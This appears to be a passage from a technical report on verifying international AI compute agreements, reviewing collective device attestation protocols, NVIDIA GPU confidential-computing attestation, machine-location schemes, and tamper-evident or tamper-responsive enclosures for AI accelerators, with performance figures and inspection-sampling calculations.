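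As an intermediate option, the verifier can receive one result for each group of devices. Ahmadi and colleagues note that the FADIA protocol lets the user choose how many measurements to combine. If SCAPI worked this way, an attacker would have to capture every device in a group to forge a passing result for it. Larger groups would make forgery harder but leave more devices to inspect after a failure. Most of the protocols in their review report on individual devices, partly because operators want to repair or disconnect devices that fail.

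### What the simulations measured

Kohnhäuser and colleagues built SCAPI on Stellaris microcontrollers, which have an 80 MHz processor and 256 kilobytes of flash memory, and connected them by ZigBee radio. They measured an average of 35 kilobits per second between neighbours, compared with a theoretical maximum of 250. They used these measurements to simulate much larger networks with fixed connections.

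| Task in the simulation | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute a new group secret | 500,000 devices, eight children each | under 2.3 seconds |
| Obtain a yes-or-no answer | several million devices, almost any tree | under 2 seconds |
| Obtain a report that names each device | 500,000 devices | about 152 seconds |

The third task is slow because the report is large, up to n/8 + 16 bytes for n devices. For 500,000 devices the maximum is 62,516 bytes, which takes more than 14 seconds to cross a single link at 35 kilobits per second, and the merged report has to cross several such links on its way up the tree. For 100,000 devices the maximum is 12,516 bytes, or about 2.9 seconds per link. A data-centre link at 100 gigabits per second would transmit that 12,516-byte report in about a microsecond.

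Kohnhäuser and colleagues calculated that SCAPI was 27 times faster than the quickest version of DARPA with 2,000 devices and 3,800 times faster with 500,000. The second figure is only a rough guide because they projected it from DARPA's published results. That version of DARPA also requires each device to store a key for every other device. In a network of 100,000 devices, 16-byte keys would take up 1.6 megabytes on each device, which is about six times the flash memory of a Stellaris but negligible on an AI accelerator.

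### Heartbeats, secret updates and frequent attestation

Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed 40 collective protocols and classified eight as able to detect a device that an attacker has taken offline. Five others limit the damage from a captured device, either by giving each device its own key or by deriving keys from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The remaining 27 offer no physical protection.

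The eight schemes that detect absence use heartbeats, secret updates, frequent attestation or a combination of these. US-AID uses DARPA's heartbeats but has no central verifier. Instead, neighbouring devices authenticate each other, check each other's software and keep separate lists of healthy and unhealthy devices. HolA combines heartbeats with frequent attestation.

slimIoT combines frequent attestation with secret updates. Each round of attestation also changes a secret, so a device that is away fails the current round and cannot take part in later ones. Ammar (2018), in *slimIoT*, used symmetric-key cryptography, which is cheap enough for small devices, and designed the protocol to report the exact status of every device in the network.

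The best method depends on what the verifier needs. DARPA's full heartbeat logs show when a device was missing, which helps an investigator reconstruct what happened. A secret update shuts out a missing device immediately, even if the verifier won't be back for a week. Frequent attestation rechecks the software every time and needs no separate presence protocol, but it is practical only if one round takes much less time than T_cap. It also interrupts the device, since a small device generally cannot do its normal work while attesting itself, as Ahmadi and colleagues note.

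### Newer protocols that exclude physical attacks

Research since SCAPI has improved the software side of collective attestation, often without covering physical attacks. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses the time gaps between checks on different devices. For example, malware might infect device A just after it attests, but before device B, which is further from the verifier, does so. If B is healthy, the verifier concludes that both devices are, although A is now infected. Malware could avoid every check by moving from device to device during such gaps.

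The TRAIN protocol makes all the devices attest at almost the same moment. In one version, each device has a real-time clock, which costs less than $0.60, and the verifier's request gives the start time. In the other, each device calculates the start time from the height of the tree and its own timer.

TRAIN also shortens the attestation itself. An 8 MHz microcontroller takes about 450 milliseconds to compute a MAC over 4 kilobytes of program memory. One of the two hardware designs TRAIN supports avoids this by keeping a record, which software cannot alter, of when the program memory last changed. The device then attests this short record instead of the whole program. The other design prevents unauthorised changes to the program, so the device only has to answer a random challenge to show it is still running.

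At the end of a TRAIN run, the verifier has separate lists of the devices that passed, failed and did not reply. Frolikov and colleagues state that TRAIN does not protect against physical attacks, whether invasive or through side channels. To use the third list for absence detection, treating a missing reply as a sign of capture, a verifier would have to run TRAIN more often than once per T_cap and stop accepting reports from any device that had failed to reply. Otherwise an attacker could extract a device's key between two runs, or keep the device out of one run and have it pass the next.

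*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for owners who manage devices through a cloud service that might misuse its access. It lets the service check the devices without gaining control of them. Its threat model covers remote software attacks and a cloud service that follows the protocol but tries to learn the owner's secrets. It excludes physical damage to the devices.

The researchers tested ESAU on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, with a hardware TPM. In a simulation of 100,000 devices based on the measured delays, attestation took 3.2 seconds in a binary tree and 1.67 seconds in a tree where each device had eight children. Like SCAPI, ESAU merges the devices' responses by XOR. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that if the merged response fails, it is hard to tell which device was responsible.

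They recommend attesting the devices every 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, ESAU would be too slow to detect a five-minute capture, even if it flagged devices that didn't respond.

### Which costs would matter in a data centre

None of these simulations modelled AI accelerators. With a data centre's power and bandwidth, even DARPA's 10 billion deliveries may be affordable.

If each signed heartbeat is 100 bytes long, every device in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would receive 10 megabytes per round. This would take 38 minutes at the 35 kilobits per second that Kohnhäuser and colleagues measured, but 8 milliseconds at 10 gigabits per second. At the faster rate, checking the signatures would take longer than receiving them. If each check takes a tenth of a millisecond, 100,000 signatures would need ten seconds of processor time on every device, which would be manageable with a round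 every ten minutes but not with one every ten seconds.

In a simpler design, the verifier would attest every accelerator directly. If a report with its certificates were 2 kilobytes, 100,000 reports would come to 200 megabytes. If checking one took a millisecond, a single core could check them all in 100 seconds, and a hundred cores could do so in one second. No accelerator would have to attest another, so a stolen key would not let an attacker forge results for half the cluster, as it might in SEDA. The verifier would also get a separate result for each device without assuming that most of them were honest. For a suspicious verifier, these advantages probably outweigh the bandwidth a tree would save.

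The security hardware on each device could limit attestation more than the network does. On the Raspberry Pi, Hsu and colleagues found that one attestation took about half a second, nearly all of it spent on TPM operations. An accelerator that had to stop computing for that long every ten minutes would lose less than 0.1 percent of its time. But accelerators that train one model together often have to wait for the slowest one. If they all attested at once, as devices do in TRAIN, the whole job would pause for half a second. If they took turns and every pause held up the others, one round would add nearly 14 hours. A separate security processor that could attest while the accelerator kept working would avoid these pauses.

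Enrolment also takes work that a faster network would not reduce. Someone has to register 100,000 keys and keep the list of approved software up to date. With SCAPI, a trusted person would also have to re-enrol any accelerator that missed an update during a repair. An owner who could do this alone could readmit a chip after extracting its keys, so the verifier would have to inspect the chip or at least approve its return.

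## What AI accelerators can attest today

NVIDIA's current data-centre GPUs contain separate security processors and can produce signed reports on their identity and firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. NVIDIA has authenticated its GPUs' firmware since the Volta generation. It added an on-chip root of trust and measured start-up with the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and kept both in the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B200).

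NVIDIA built these features for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data and model secret from the company that runs the machine. NVIDIA publishes few technical details, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs much of the system from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages.

A GPU is not a complete TEE on its own (Intel, 2026). It works with a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host machine's operator cannot read it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The customer's program starts inside the confidential VM, which sends work to the GPU over an encrypted channel.

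### From the factory to the report

Gu and colleagues' account of the H100 gives this sequence:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. According to NVIDIA, no software, firmware or host system ever has access to the private key.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware. Each stage then checks the next before running it.
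3. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and certifies this key with the one from the factory.
4. The GPU and its driver in the confidential VM agree on a shared secret. From this they derive 44 keys to protect the traffic between them.
5. A verifier program in the confidential VM collects a chain of five certificates. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain.
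6. The GPU returns a signed report containing 64 measurement records and details of its driver and firmware versions.
7. The verifier downloads signed lists of expected values from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

The verifier in this sequence runs on the machine under inspection, so a remote party also needs evidence about the confidential VM. Intel offers a service that verifies the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's verifying service, and returns a signed result covering both. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. The result lists each GPU's model and unique identifier, and shows whether its nonce and measurements matched. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure and claims for a single Blackwell GPU as for a Hopper one.

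Anyone who relies on this result has to trust NVIDIA both as a manufacturer and as the operator of an online service. A customer can run the GPU verifier locally, but it still gets its expected values and certificate status from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's verifying service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error. A treaty verifier that required a fresh result every few minutes would therefore need a way to tell an outage at NVIDIA from a cluster that had stopped reporting.

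### What a passing report leaves out

The GPU's report covers its firmware, driver and configuration, but does not identify the customer's training program, for which NVIDIA has no list of expected values. The CPU's report can cover the software that the confidential VM loads at launch, but AI developers often write Python programs that load more code as they run, and launch measurements can miss that code.

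Neither report records how many operations a training run used, what data it processed or what model it produced. Proposed workload certificates are meant to cover the training run itself. Intel's published sample results also contain no field for a GPU's location or for whether anyone has opened it.

An attestation report can go out of date quickly. Changes to confidential mode take effect when the GPU resets, so an owner could pass a check and then restart the GPU in ordinary mode. The verifier would not find out until the next check.

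Outsiders can do little to judge the measured firmware because most of it is secret. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host and found that confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public documentation explains what those fields do. They also found unencrypted control information in messages between the CPU and GPU, and reported their findings to NVIDIA. A rival state would probably want much more access before accepting NVIDIA's list of good firmware.

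Few users of commercial AI services can check any of these reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none offered NVIDIA's confidential computing through its API. It judged that vendors could meet a requirement for attested inference (running a finished model inside a TEE) within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure. Training is further behind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that current work on confidential computing for AI concentrates on inference.

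### From one GPU to eight

The first Hopper software could assign only one confidential GPU to each confidential VM, so it was of little use for training large models, in which many GPUs constantly exchange data.

NVIDIA later added a mode for Hopper called Protected PCIe, after the standard connection between a CPU and its GPUs. According to NVIDIA, it places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential VM, and attestation covers the switches as well. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. It supports only this number of GPUs and switches, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

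Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, in systems of up to eight GPUs, so Ansari's statement that confidential computing does not yet support work across several GPUs is out of date. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as extending confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Even a full rack is small compared with a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. At eight GPUs per request, attesting such a cluster once would take 12,500 requests to Intel's service. The verifier would get a separate result for each request and would still need evidence of which machines had worked on the same training run.

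### What encryption costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the overhead of confidential mode on one server with eight B200s. Each workload ran twice on the same GPUs and disks, once in ordinary mode and once in confidential mode with the program inside an Intel TDX confidential VM.

| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
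|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, patched software | under 1% in most tests |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs | 13% |
| Training the same model in 8-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs | 24% |

The GPUs calculated at almost full speed, and nearly all the extra time went on communication. Encryption added about 12 microseconds each time the CPU sent the GPU a piece of work. In one inference test, the CPU did this about 185 times per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by sending many pieces of work together.

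The 34–39 percent slowdown had a related cause. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait while standard software copied each result back to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid removed most of the delay by moving the copying to a background process.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent and accounted for the whole slowdown in training. Software cannot remove this overhead. If a 13 percent slowdown applied to an entire cluster, a 90-day training run would take nearly 12 days longer. A developer would notice the delay, but a state might accept it to get a treaty it wanted.

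The figure for a large cluster could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid expect a newer standard for connecting devices to confidential VMs to make this unnecessary. They also did not measure how long attestation takes, so their results don't show how much repeating it every few minutes would slow training.

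To prevent leaks, confidential mode also disables the tools that normally show in detail what a GPU is doing. While the mode is on, an inspector cannot use those tools to recognise a forbidden training run.

### Other makers' accelerators

Ansari considers NVIDIA's system the most relevant to governing advanced AI because its TEE is on the accelerator itself. Ansari expects Arm's confidential computing design to be useful mainly for monitoring inference on devices outside data centres. Gu and colleagues cite research designs for other kinds of AI chip, whose makers generally have more freedom to change the hardware.

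Google offers confidential VMs to its cloud customers, but *Beyond Training* found that Google's interface for running Gemini models did not offer execution inside a TEE. A treaty that relied only on NVIDIA's attestation reports would leave out clusters built from Google's TPUs or any other maker's chips. Covering chips from several makers would take extra work because, according to *AI Security Priorities*, there is no common standard for attesting different TEEs.

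### When the owner is the attacker

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model covers an attacker who controls the server's operating system, intercepts traffic between the CPU and GPU, installs different firmware, or removes the GPU from the server. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. They say modern packaging makes such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. These obstacles would deter a thief with one stolen GPU more than an owner with thousands, who could ruin some while learning.

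The exclusion of physical attacks is partly a choice about performance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards TEEs with very low overhead, even at the expense of resistance to such attacks. It regards commercial confidential computing as a joint product of chip makers and cloud operators, in which the chip maker protects the customer against hostile software and the cloud operator keeps intruders out of the building.

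In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protections of widely used TEEs from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that one of these attacks also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's confidential VM. Intel (2025) responded that it still considered such physical attacks out of scope.

A treaty verifier cannot respond as a cloud customer can, by choosing an operator with better security. If the data centre's owner can forge the CPU's report, even a genuine report from the GPU is not enough, because the verifier no longer knows what software is sending work to the GPU.

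This also affects absence detection, because the heartbeat interval must be short enough to detect the fastest attack on either the server's CPU or the GPU.

### Proof of Cloud: tying a machine to a data centre

Attestation reports do not normally show who hosts a machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) suggests that cloud providers publish the unique identifiers of their CPUs. A customer could then look up the identifier from a report and confirm that the CPU belongs to the provider.

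*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) adds a second source of evidence, a TPM that the cloud provider has certified as part of its infrastructure. The confidential VM gives the verifier two signed reports, one from the CPU's TEE and one from the TPM. Both contain measurements of the software that started the VM, so the verifier can compare the two sets.

The comparison is meant to catch an attacker who runs the VM on a machine at home and forwards TPM reports from a genuine cloud server. If the measurements differ, the verifier rejects both reports. An attacker who controls all the software on both machines might be able to make the measurements match, so the design has a stronger version for customers who rent an entire server. In that version, the key that signs the TPM report is available only if the server started with approved software. The VM includes a digest of the matching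 public key in its CPU report, which ties the two reports to the same server.

The verifier has to trust the chip maker and the owner of the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This argument is plausible when the provider has no stake in what its customers compute, but it fails when the provider is the developer under inspection or a government can order it to cooperate. Proof of Cloud might still help if two rival states agreed to rent computing power from a provider in a third country that both trusted.

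The researchers built their prototype for Intel CPUs on Google Cloud and did not extend it to GPUs. They also assume that nobody compromised the server before it reached the data centre.

### TEE Anchor: an organisation's endorsement

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposed a simpler way to show who manages a machine. The organisation in charge reads the CPU's unique identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker and issues its own certificate for that identifier. During attestation, the verifier checks the CPU's report as usual, then confirms that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate.

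This prevents an attacker from presenting an outside machine as one of the organisation's. Stealing the outside machine's attestation key would not help, because the chip maker's certificate links that key to the wrong identifier. The organisation can also withdraw its endorsement as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a problem, without waiting for the chip maker to act.

TEE Anchor's extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for obtaining the TPM report that Proof of Cloud needs. TEE Anchor also works with CPUs from several makers, whereas AMD and Intel each have a similar scheme that covers only its own CPUs.

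The verifier has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the endorsing organisation. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the endorsed machines. If a cluster's owner endorsed its own machines, the certificates would show only that the machines belonged to the party being checked.

An inspectorate could issue the certificates instead, after examining each machine. NVIDIA's reports contain a unique identifier for each GPU, so the inspectorate could endorse accelerators in the same way. This would solve the problem of an owner substituting one genuine chip for another. But if the owner opened an endorsed machine after the inspectors left, its certificate would remain valid unless the inspectors found out and revoked it.

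Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keep a shared register of machines and their locations. Members may have to visit a machine in person before adding it, and each addition needs a majority vote. Sakurai considers this process costly, but it may suit rival states better than one organisation's signature, since neither side could add a machine alone.

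### MITRE's framework: attestation every minute

Neither scheme prevents a machine from changing after it passes a check. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research non-profit MITRE and two companies, proposes repeating attestation for as long as a program runs. The default interval is 60 seconds, and a verifier can demand an extra check at any time.

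The framework adds evidence about what happens after launch. Software inside the confidential VM checks whether anyone has altered the operating system kernel, and watches for unexpected programs and network connections. These checks could reveal an intruder who left the original files unchanged. They show less about the work on the GPU, because manufacturers have not yet standardised the necessary data. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight GPU reports, and the whole server fails attestation if any one of them fails.

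Spina and colleagues' system also marks a machine as failed and withdraws trust if the machine sends no evidence for two intervals. It can also withhold the keys that the machine needs to decrypt its data. Each report carries a number higher than the last, so nobody can reuse an old one.

For 100,000 GPUs, the default interval would require checking an average of 1,667 GPU reports a second. Spina and colleagues leave each operator to determine whether its systems can handle that load.

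The verifier must trust the makers of the CPU and GPU and the software that checks the evidence. That software runs inside or next to the protected area and sends out only a signed result, which keeps the owner's secrets private but prevents the verifier from examining the raw evidence. The framework relies on the cloud provider's security to prevent physical attacks, such as opening and probing chips. A verifier that distrusts the provider therefore gets better evidence about software, but no protection for the keys used to sign that evidence.

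The rule about silence looks much like absence detection, and with the default settings it would flag a machine that was away for more than about two minutes. But the framework lets a restarted machine regain trust by passing a complete new attestation. As with TRAIN, detecting physical capture would require the verifier to reject reports from any machine that had gone silent, at least until someone had inspected it.

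## Enclosures that record or respond to tampering

An enclosure around an accelerator makes it harder for an owner with laboratory equipment to reach the signing key. Depending on its design, the enclosure can also show that someone has broken in, or erase the key before the intruder reaches it.

### Evidence, response and proofing

Tamper evidence makes physical interference detectable afterwards. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives the example of "tattle-tale containers", which once carried secret keys printed on paper. A thief could still open one, but the owner would see the damage and stop using the keys.

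Tamper response is an automatic reaction to interference. Banks, for example, protect customers' PINs with hardware security modules, small computers in strong metal cases. In early models, the power supply to the key memory ran through switches in the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys.

A tamper-proof device is one that nobody can successfully interfere with. The IBM 4758, a leading security module of the early 2000s, was among the closest to this. Anderson and his students worked on it for about five years and never found a way through the hardware, but they could make it leak PINs and keys by exploiting flaws in its banking software.

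Writers on AI governance often use "tamper-proof" to describe a strong tamper response. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the term to a chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone breaks in. It rates the feasibility of such chips as medium and estimates that they will take one to five years. Baker and colleagues combine tamper-proofing with a lock that blocks forbidden work on the chip, which would restrain even an undeclared cluster. They warn of major technical challenges and serious trade-offs.

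### How a mesh detects a hole

Many secure enclosures contain a conductive mesh, a sheet of fine metal tracks that covers the circuit. If a drill goes through the sheet, it cuts a track, and a monitoring circuit inside detects the change in electrical resistance and erases the keys.

The spacing of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is sure to detect. In a later IBM module, the tracks were at most 0.3 millimetres apart and ran across four layers with no visible gaps.

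If a mesh measures only resistance, an attacker might bypass a track with a resistor of the same value. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) designed a cover that also measures capacitance, the ability of neighbouring tracks to store electric charge. The capacitances are tiny and nearby objects affect them, so a bypass is harder to hide.

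The cover is 14 centimetres square and is made with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology. It has two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross to form a grid. The tracks are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart, so a hole 0.3 millimetres across must cut at least one electrode in each layer.

### A key derived from the cover

The cover is also a physical unclonable function (PUF), an object whose random manufacturing variations act as a fingerprint that is very hard to copy. No two covers have quite the same capacitances. Immler and colleagues use these differences to produce a key:

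1. In the factory, a circuit under the cover measures 128 small differences in capacitance across the grid.
2. It rounds each one to one of about 40 levels and derives a key from the results. It encrypts the device's secrets with this key and then discards the key, keeping only some helper data for correcting small measurement errors.
3. Each time the device starts, the circuit checks for broken or touching tracks. It then measures the cover again, reconstructs the key and decrypts the secrets.
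4. While the device runs, the circuit keeps monitoring the cover. If it detects a breach, it erases the decrypted secrets from memory.

The key is not stored anywhere while the power is off. If someone drills through the cover during that time, the measurements change and the circuit cannot reconstruct the key.

A single hole spoils at least 23 of the grid's 128 values. The values come from measuring 8 pairs of electrodes in one layer against each of the 16 electrodes in the other. Cutting an electrode in the first layer spoils all 16 values for its pair, and cutting one in the other layer spoils 8 values, one for each pair. One value falls in both groups, so the minimum is 16 + 8 − 1 = 23. Each value provides at least 3.46 bits of the key, or about 80 bits in total, so an attacker would have to search roughly 2⁸⁰ possibilities to recover them.

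Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and drilled holes in several. Unrepaired holes did at least as much damage as this calculation predicts, but repaired holes did less. After they drilled a 5-millimetre hole and reconnected the electrodes with thin copper wire, 18 values were still wrong. That amounts to about 62 bits, which they no longer considered safe from a computer search. A repaired 0.3-millimetre hole left only 8 wrong values, or about 28 bits. In both cases, a separate check on the total capacitances would have detected the tampering. They had also made the larger repair easier by doing part of it before fitting the cover. Still, the loss of the key is not enough protection by itself against someone skilled at repairs.

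Temperature also changes the capacitances, so the circuit has to correct for these changes without also correcting for those caused by drilling. Tests on three covers between −20 and +60 °C suggested that rounding the measurements to fewer, wider levels could compensate for the temperature changes. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) designed an error-correcting code for this problem in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*. In their simulations, the code corrected ordinary noise but left an attacker who had drilled through the cover with 100 bits of uncertainty about the key. They described this as a step towards commercial use.

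### When the power is off

An accelerator may spend weeks in a crate or on a repair bench. The main types of protection behave differently during that time.

| Protection | While the power is off | When the power returns |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Needs no power and keeps the mark of any break | Somebody has to inspect it |
| Continuously monitored mesh | Needs a battery to monitor the mesh and preserve the keys | The keys are intact if nobody broke in and the battery lasted |
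| PUF cover | Needs no power, but cannot react to a break-in | A damaged cover no longer yields the key |

The battery also adds weight, rules out long storage and narrows the range of safe temperatures. Immler and colleagues note that one IBM module was rated only for 10 to 35 °C, and that makers typically send such devices by priority shipping in insulated boxes. An aircraft hold can be as cold as −40 °C, and Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

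A PUF cover needs no battery but may react too slowly to an attack on a running device. Garb and colleagues say that just measuring a cover takes 50 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne (2025) say in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that generating the key might take seconds. They suggest pairing a PUF with active sensors that respond within about a millisecond.

### The flexHEG enclosure

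Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed security system for AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) proposes putting an AI chip, its memory and its other components inside a secure enclosure, along with a guarantee processor, a second chip that checks how the AI chip is used. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips.

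A mesh or a sensor that measures how radio waves travel inside the enclosure could trigger the tamper response. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, sudden voltage changes, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling one.

The tamper response wipes all secrets from both chips, including the private key that signs reports. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the design, which keeps the keys in battery-powered memory and also triggers the response if the battery fails.

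A chip without its key cannot sign reports, but it can still compute. The 2025 design therefore includes an optional step that permanently disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne discuss three ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send a destructive surge of voltage through the chip. This needs only simple additions to the circuit board, so it could suit existing accelerators.
- Antifuses, tiny components that a high voltage permanently connects, could be built into the chip in their thousands or millions. The chip would stop working once they had been set. This is highly effective, but the manufacturer has to design it in from the start.
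- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy parts of the chip. This is more experimental and raises safety concerns.

A PUF might disable the chip without destroying anything if the chip needed firmware that only the PUF key could decrypt. But one unencrypted copy of the firmware would let an attacker unlock every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

Nobody had publicly broken the best commercial enclosures by April 2025, but Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably defeat them. The 2024 report had called this unclear. The cost of defeating each enclosure is unknown, but it matters because an owner who wanted thousands of unrestricted accelerators might have to pay it thousands of times.

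### Why evidence can be enough for verification

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verifying how chips have been used. A state that secretly cheats on a verification treaty wants others to believe it is complying, since a state willing to break the treaty openly would have no reason to fake the reports. An enclosure that reliably shows damage can therefore deter secret cheating without physically preventing it.

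A guarantee about future use, however, holds only if breaking into the enclosure disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the limits on its use. Suppose a state promises that its chips will block training of any model above a certain size for the next five years. If it later abandons the promise, it can openly break into the enclosures and remove the limit. Other states would then learn nothing new from evidence of tampering.

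Tamper evidence also reveals tampering only when someone inspects the enclosure. If inspectors come once a year, an owner could extract a key soon after one visit and sign false reports until the next. A large training run can finish within a few months, so yearly inspections might reveal a violation only after the model is complete.

Simpler technology may be enough for enclosures that only record tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. They estimate that this would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Petrie and colleagues consider occasional inspections a practical necessity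 for early flexHEGs, so someone must keep a register of each device's owner and location.

### How many enclosures to inspect

Inspectors do not need to examine every enclosure. If the owner has opened a fraction p of a large fleet, and inspectors choose n devices at random, the probability that they find at least one opened device is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the owner has opened 1 percent of the accelerators in a fleet and an inspection always detects a break-in, inspecting 300 chosen at random gives about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that was opened. The size of the fleet makes almost no difference, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million accelerators as for 100,000.

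If an inspection detects a break-in only with probability d, p becomes p × d in the formula. The result is sensitive to both numbers:

| Share of fleet opened | Chance that an inspection detects a break-in | Chance that 300 inspections find a case | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | about 300 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | about 3,000 |

Sampling therefore detects large-scale tampering well but is poor at finding a few opened chips. Missing a few may be acceptable if the concern is a huge training run, since 0.1 percent of 100,000 accelerators is only 100. It is less acceptable if the owner can learn from those few how to defeat the other enclosures without leaving a mark.

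The inspectors must also choose the sample themselves and reach the devices before the owner can swap them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company might report tampered devices as lost. A verifier could guard against this by treating any missing chip as if it had been opened.

### Fitting an enclosure around an accelerator

**Cooling.** A bank's security module can sit in a solid block of resin, but an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report estimates what would happen if the heat from a 700-watt chip had to pass through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick. The temperature difference across the wall is

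ΔT = P·L / (k·A) = (700 × 0.02) / (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43 °C

where P is the power in watts, L the thickness in metres, k the thermal conductivity of copper and A the area of the chip in square metres. With the outside of the wall at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C. A wall a tenth as thick would add only about 4 °C, but a mesh would also need insulating layers, and plastic conducts heat far less well than copper.

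Other designs let the coolant through. A sealed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Air could flow through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, while a radio sensor checks whether the foam's shape has changed.

**Data links.** Accelerators have more connections than security modules, and some are more delicate. The enclosure protects data only while it is inside, so any data that leaves must be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of its computing power. Encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11 percent, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. These estimates cover only the arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid measured a 13 percent slowdown in training on B200s, which suggests that the actual overhead could be higher.

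**Repair.** Immler and colleagues designed their cover so that even the rightful owner could not service the hardware inside. A faulty accelerator in its own enclosure can be replaced as a unit, but a failure in a shared enclosure is harder to handle. If each accelerator had a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight would have a 66 percent chance of going a year without a failure, and one with 72 would have a 2.5 percent chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares, which is easier when the accelerators connect through central switches than when they form a grid, as Google's TPUs do.

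Repairs also give attackers an opportunity. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors in some older security modules on one visit and take the keys on the next. Later, better products kept batteries and other replaceable parts outside the protected core.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that data-centre operators would normally accept a 1 to 2 percent increase in total cost, 5 percent if regulations required it, and perhaps 20 percent with strong support from senior leadership. The 2024 report found no major reason to expect enclosures to be expensive, but there was no finished design to price.

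**Accidental triggering.** More sensitive sensors miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Vibration and electrical interference can set them off, and Anderson considers temperature the worst problem. This is a concern for accelerators because they can get very hot. A false alarm means an unnecessary inspection if the enclosure only records tampering, but the loss of an accelerator if it destroys the chip.

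An enemy might also try to destroy a whole cluster by triggering every enclosure at once. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

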